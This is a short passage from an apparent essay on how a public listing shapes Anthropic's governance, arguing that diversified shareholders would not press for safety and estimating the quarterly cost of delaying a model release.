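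Giving public shareholders more votes wouldn't necessarily help. Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) argues that diversified fund managers have much less reason to restrain harmful companies than the theory of universal owners predicts. If Anthropic had listed with one vote per share, BlackRock and Vanguard would in time have become two of its most powerful voters, and neither has shown much interest in what AI labs do about safety. The founders' share blocks funds that want more outside testing, but it also blocks the probably larger number that want a model released by the end of the quarter.

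Anthropic hasn't yet had to choose in front of its new shareholders. Suppose a model would add 10% to its revenue and the board delays it by a month. At the third-quarter rate, that costs:

$16.8 billion ÷ 3 × 10% = $560 million

When Anthropic was private, only its own investors would have seen the gap. Now the gap will appear in a quarterly report, and analysts will ask about it on the next earnings call.
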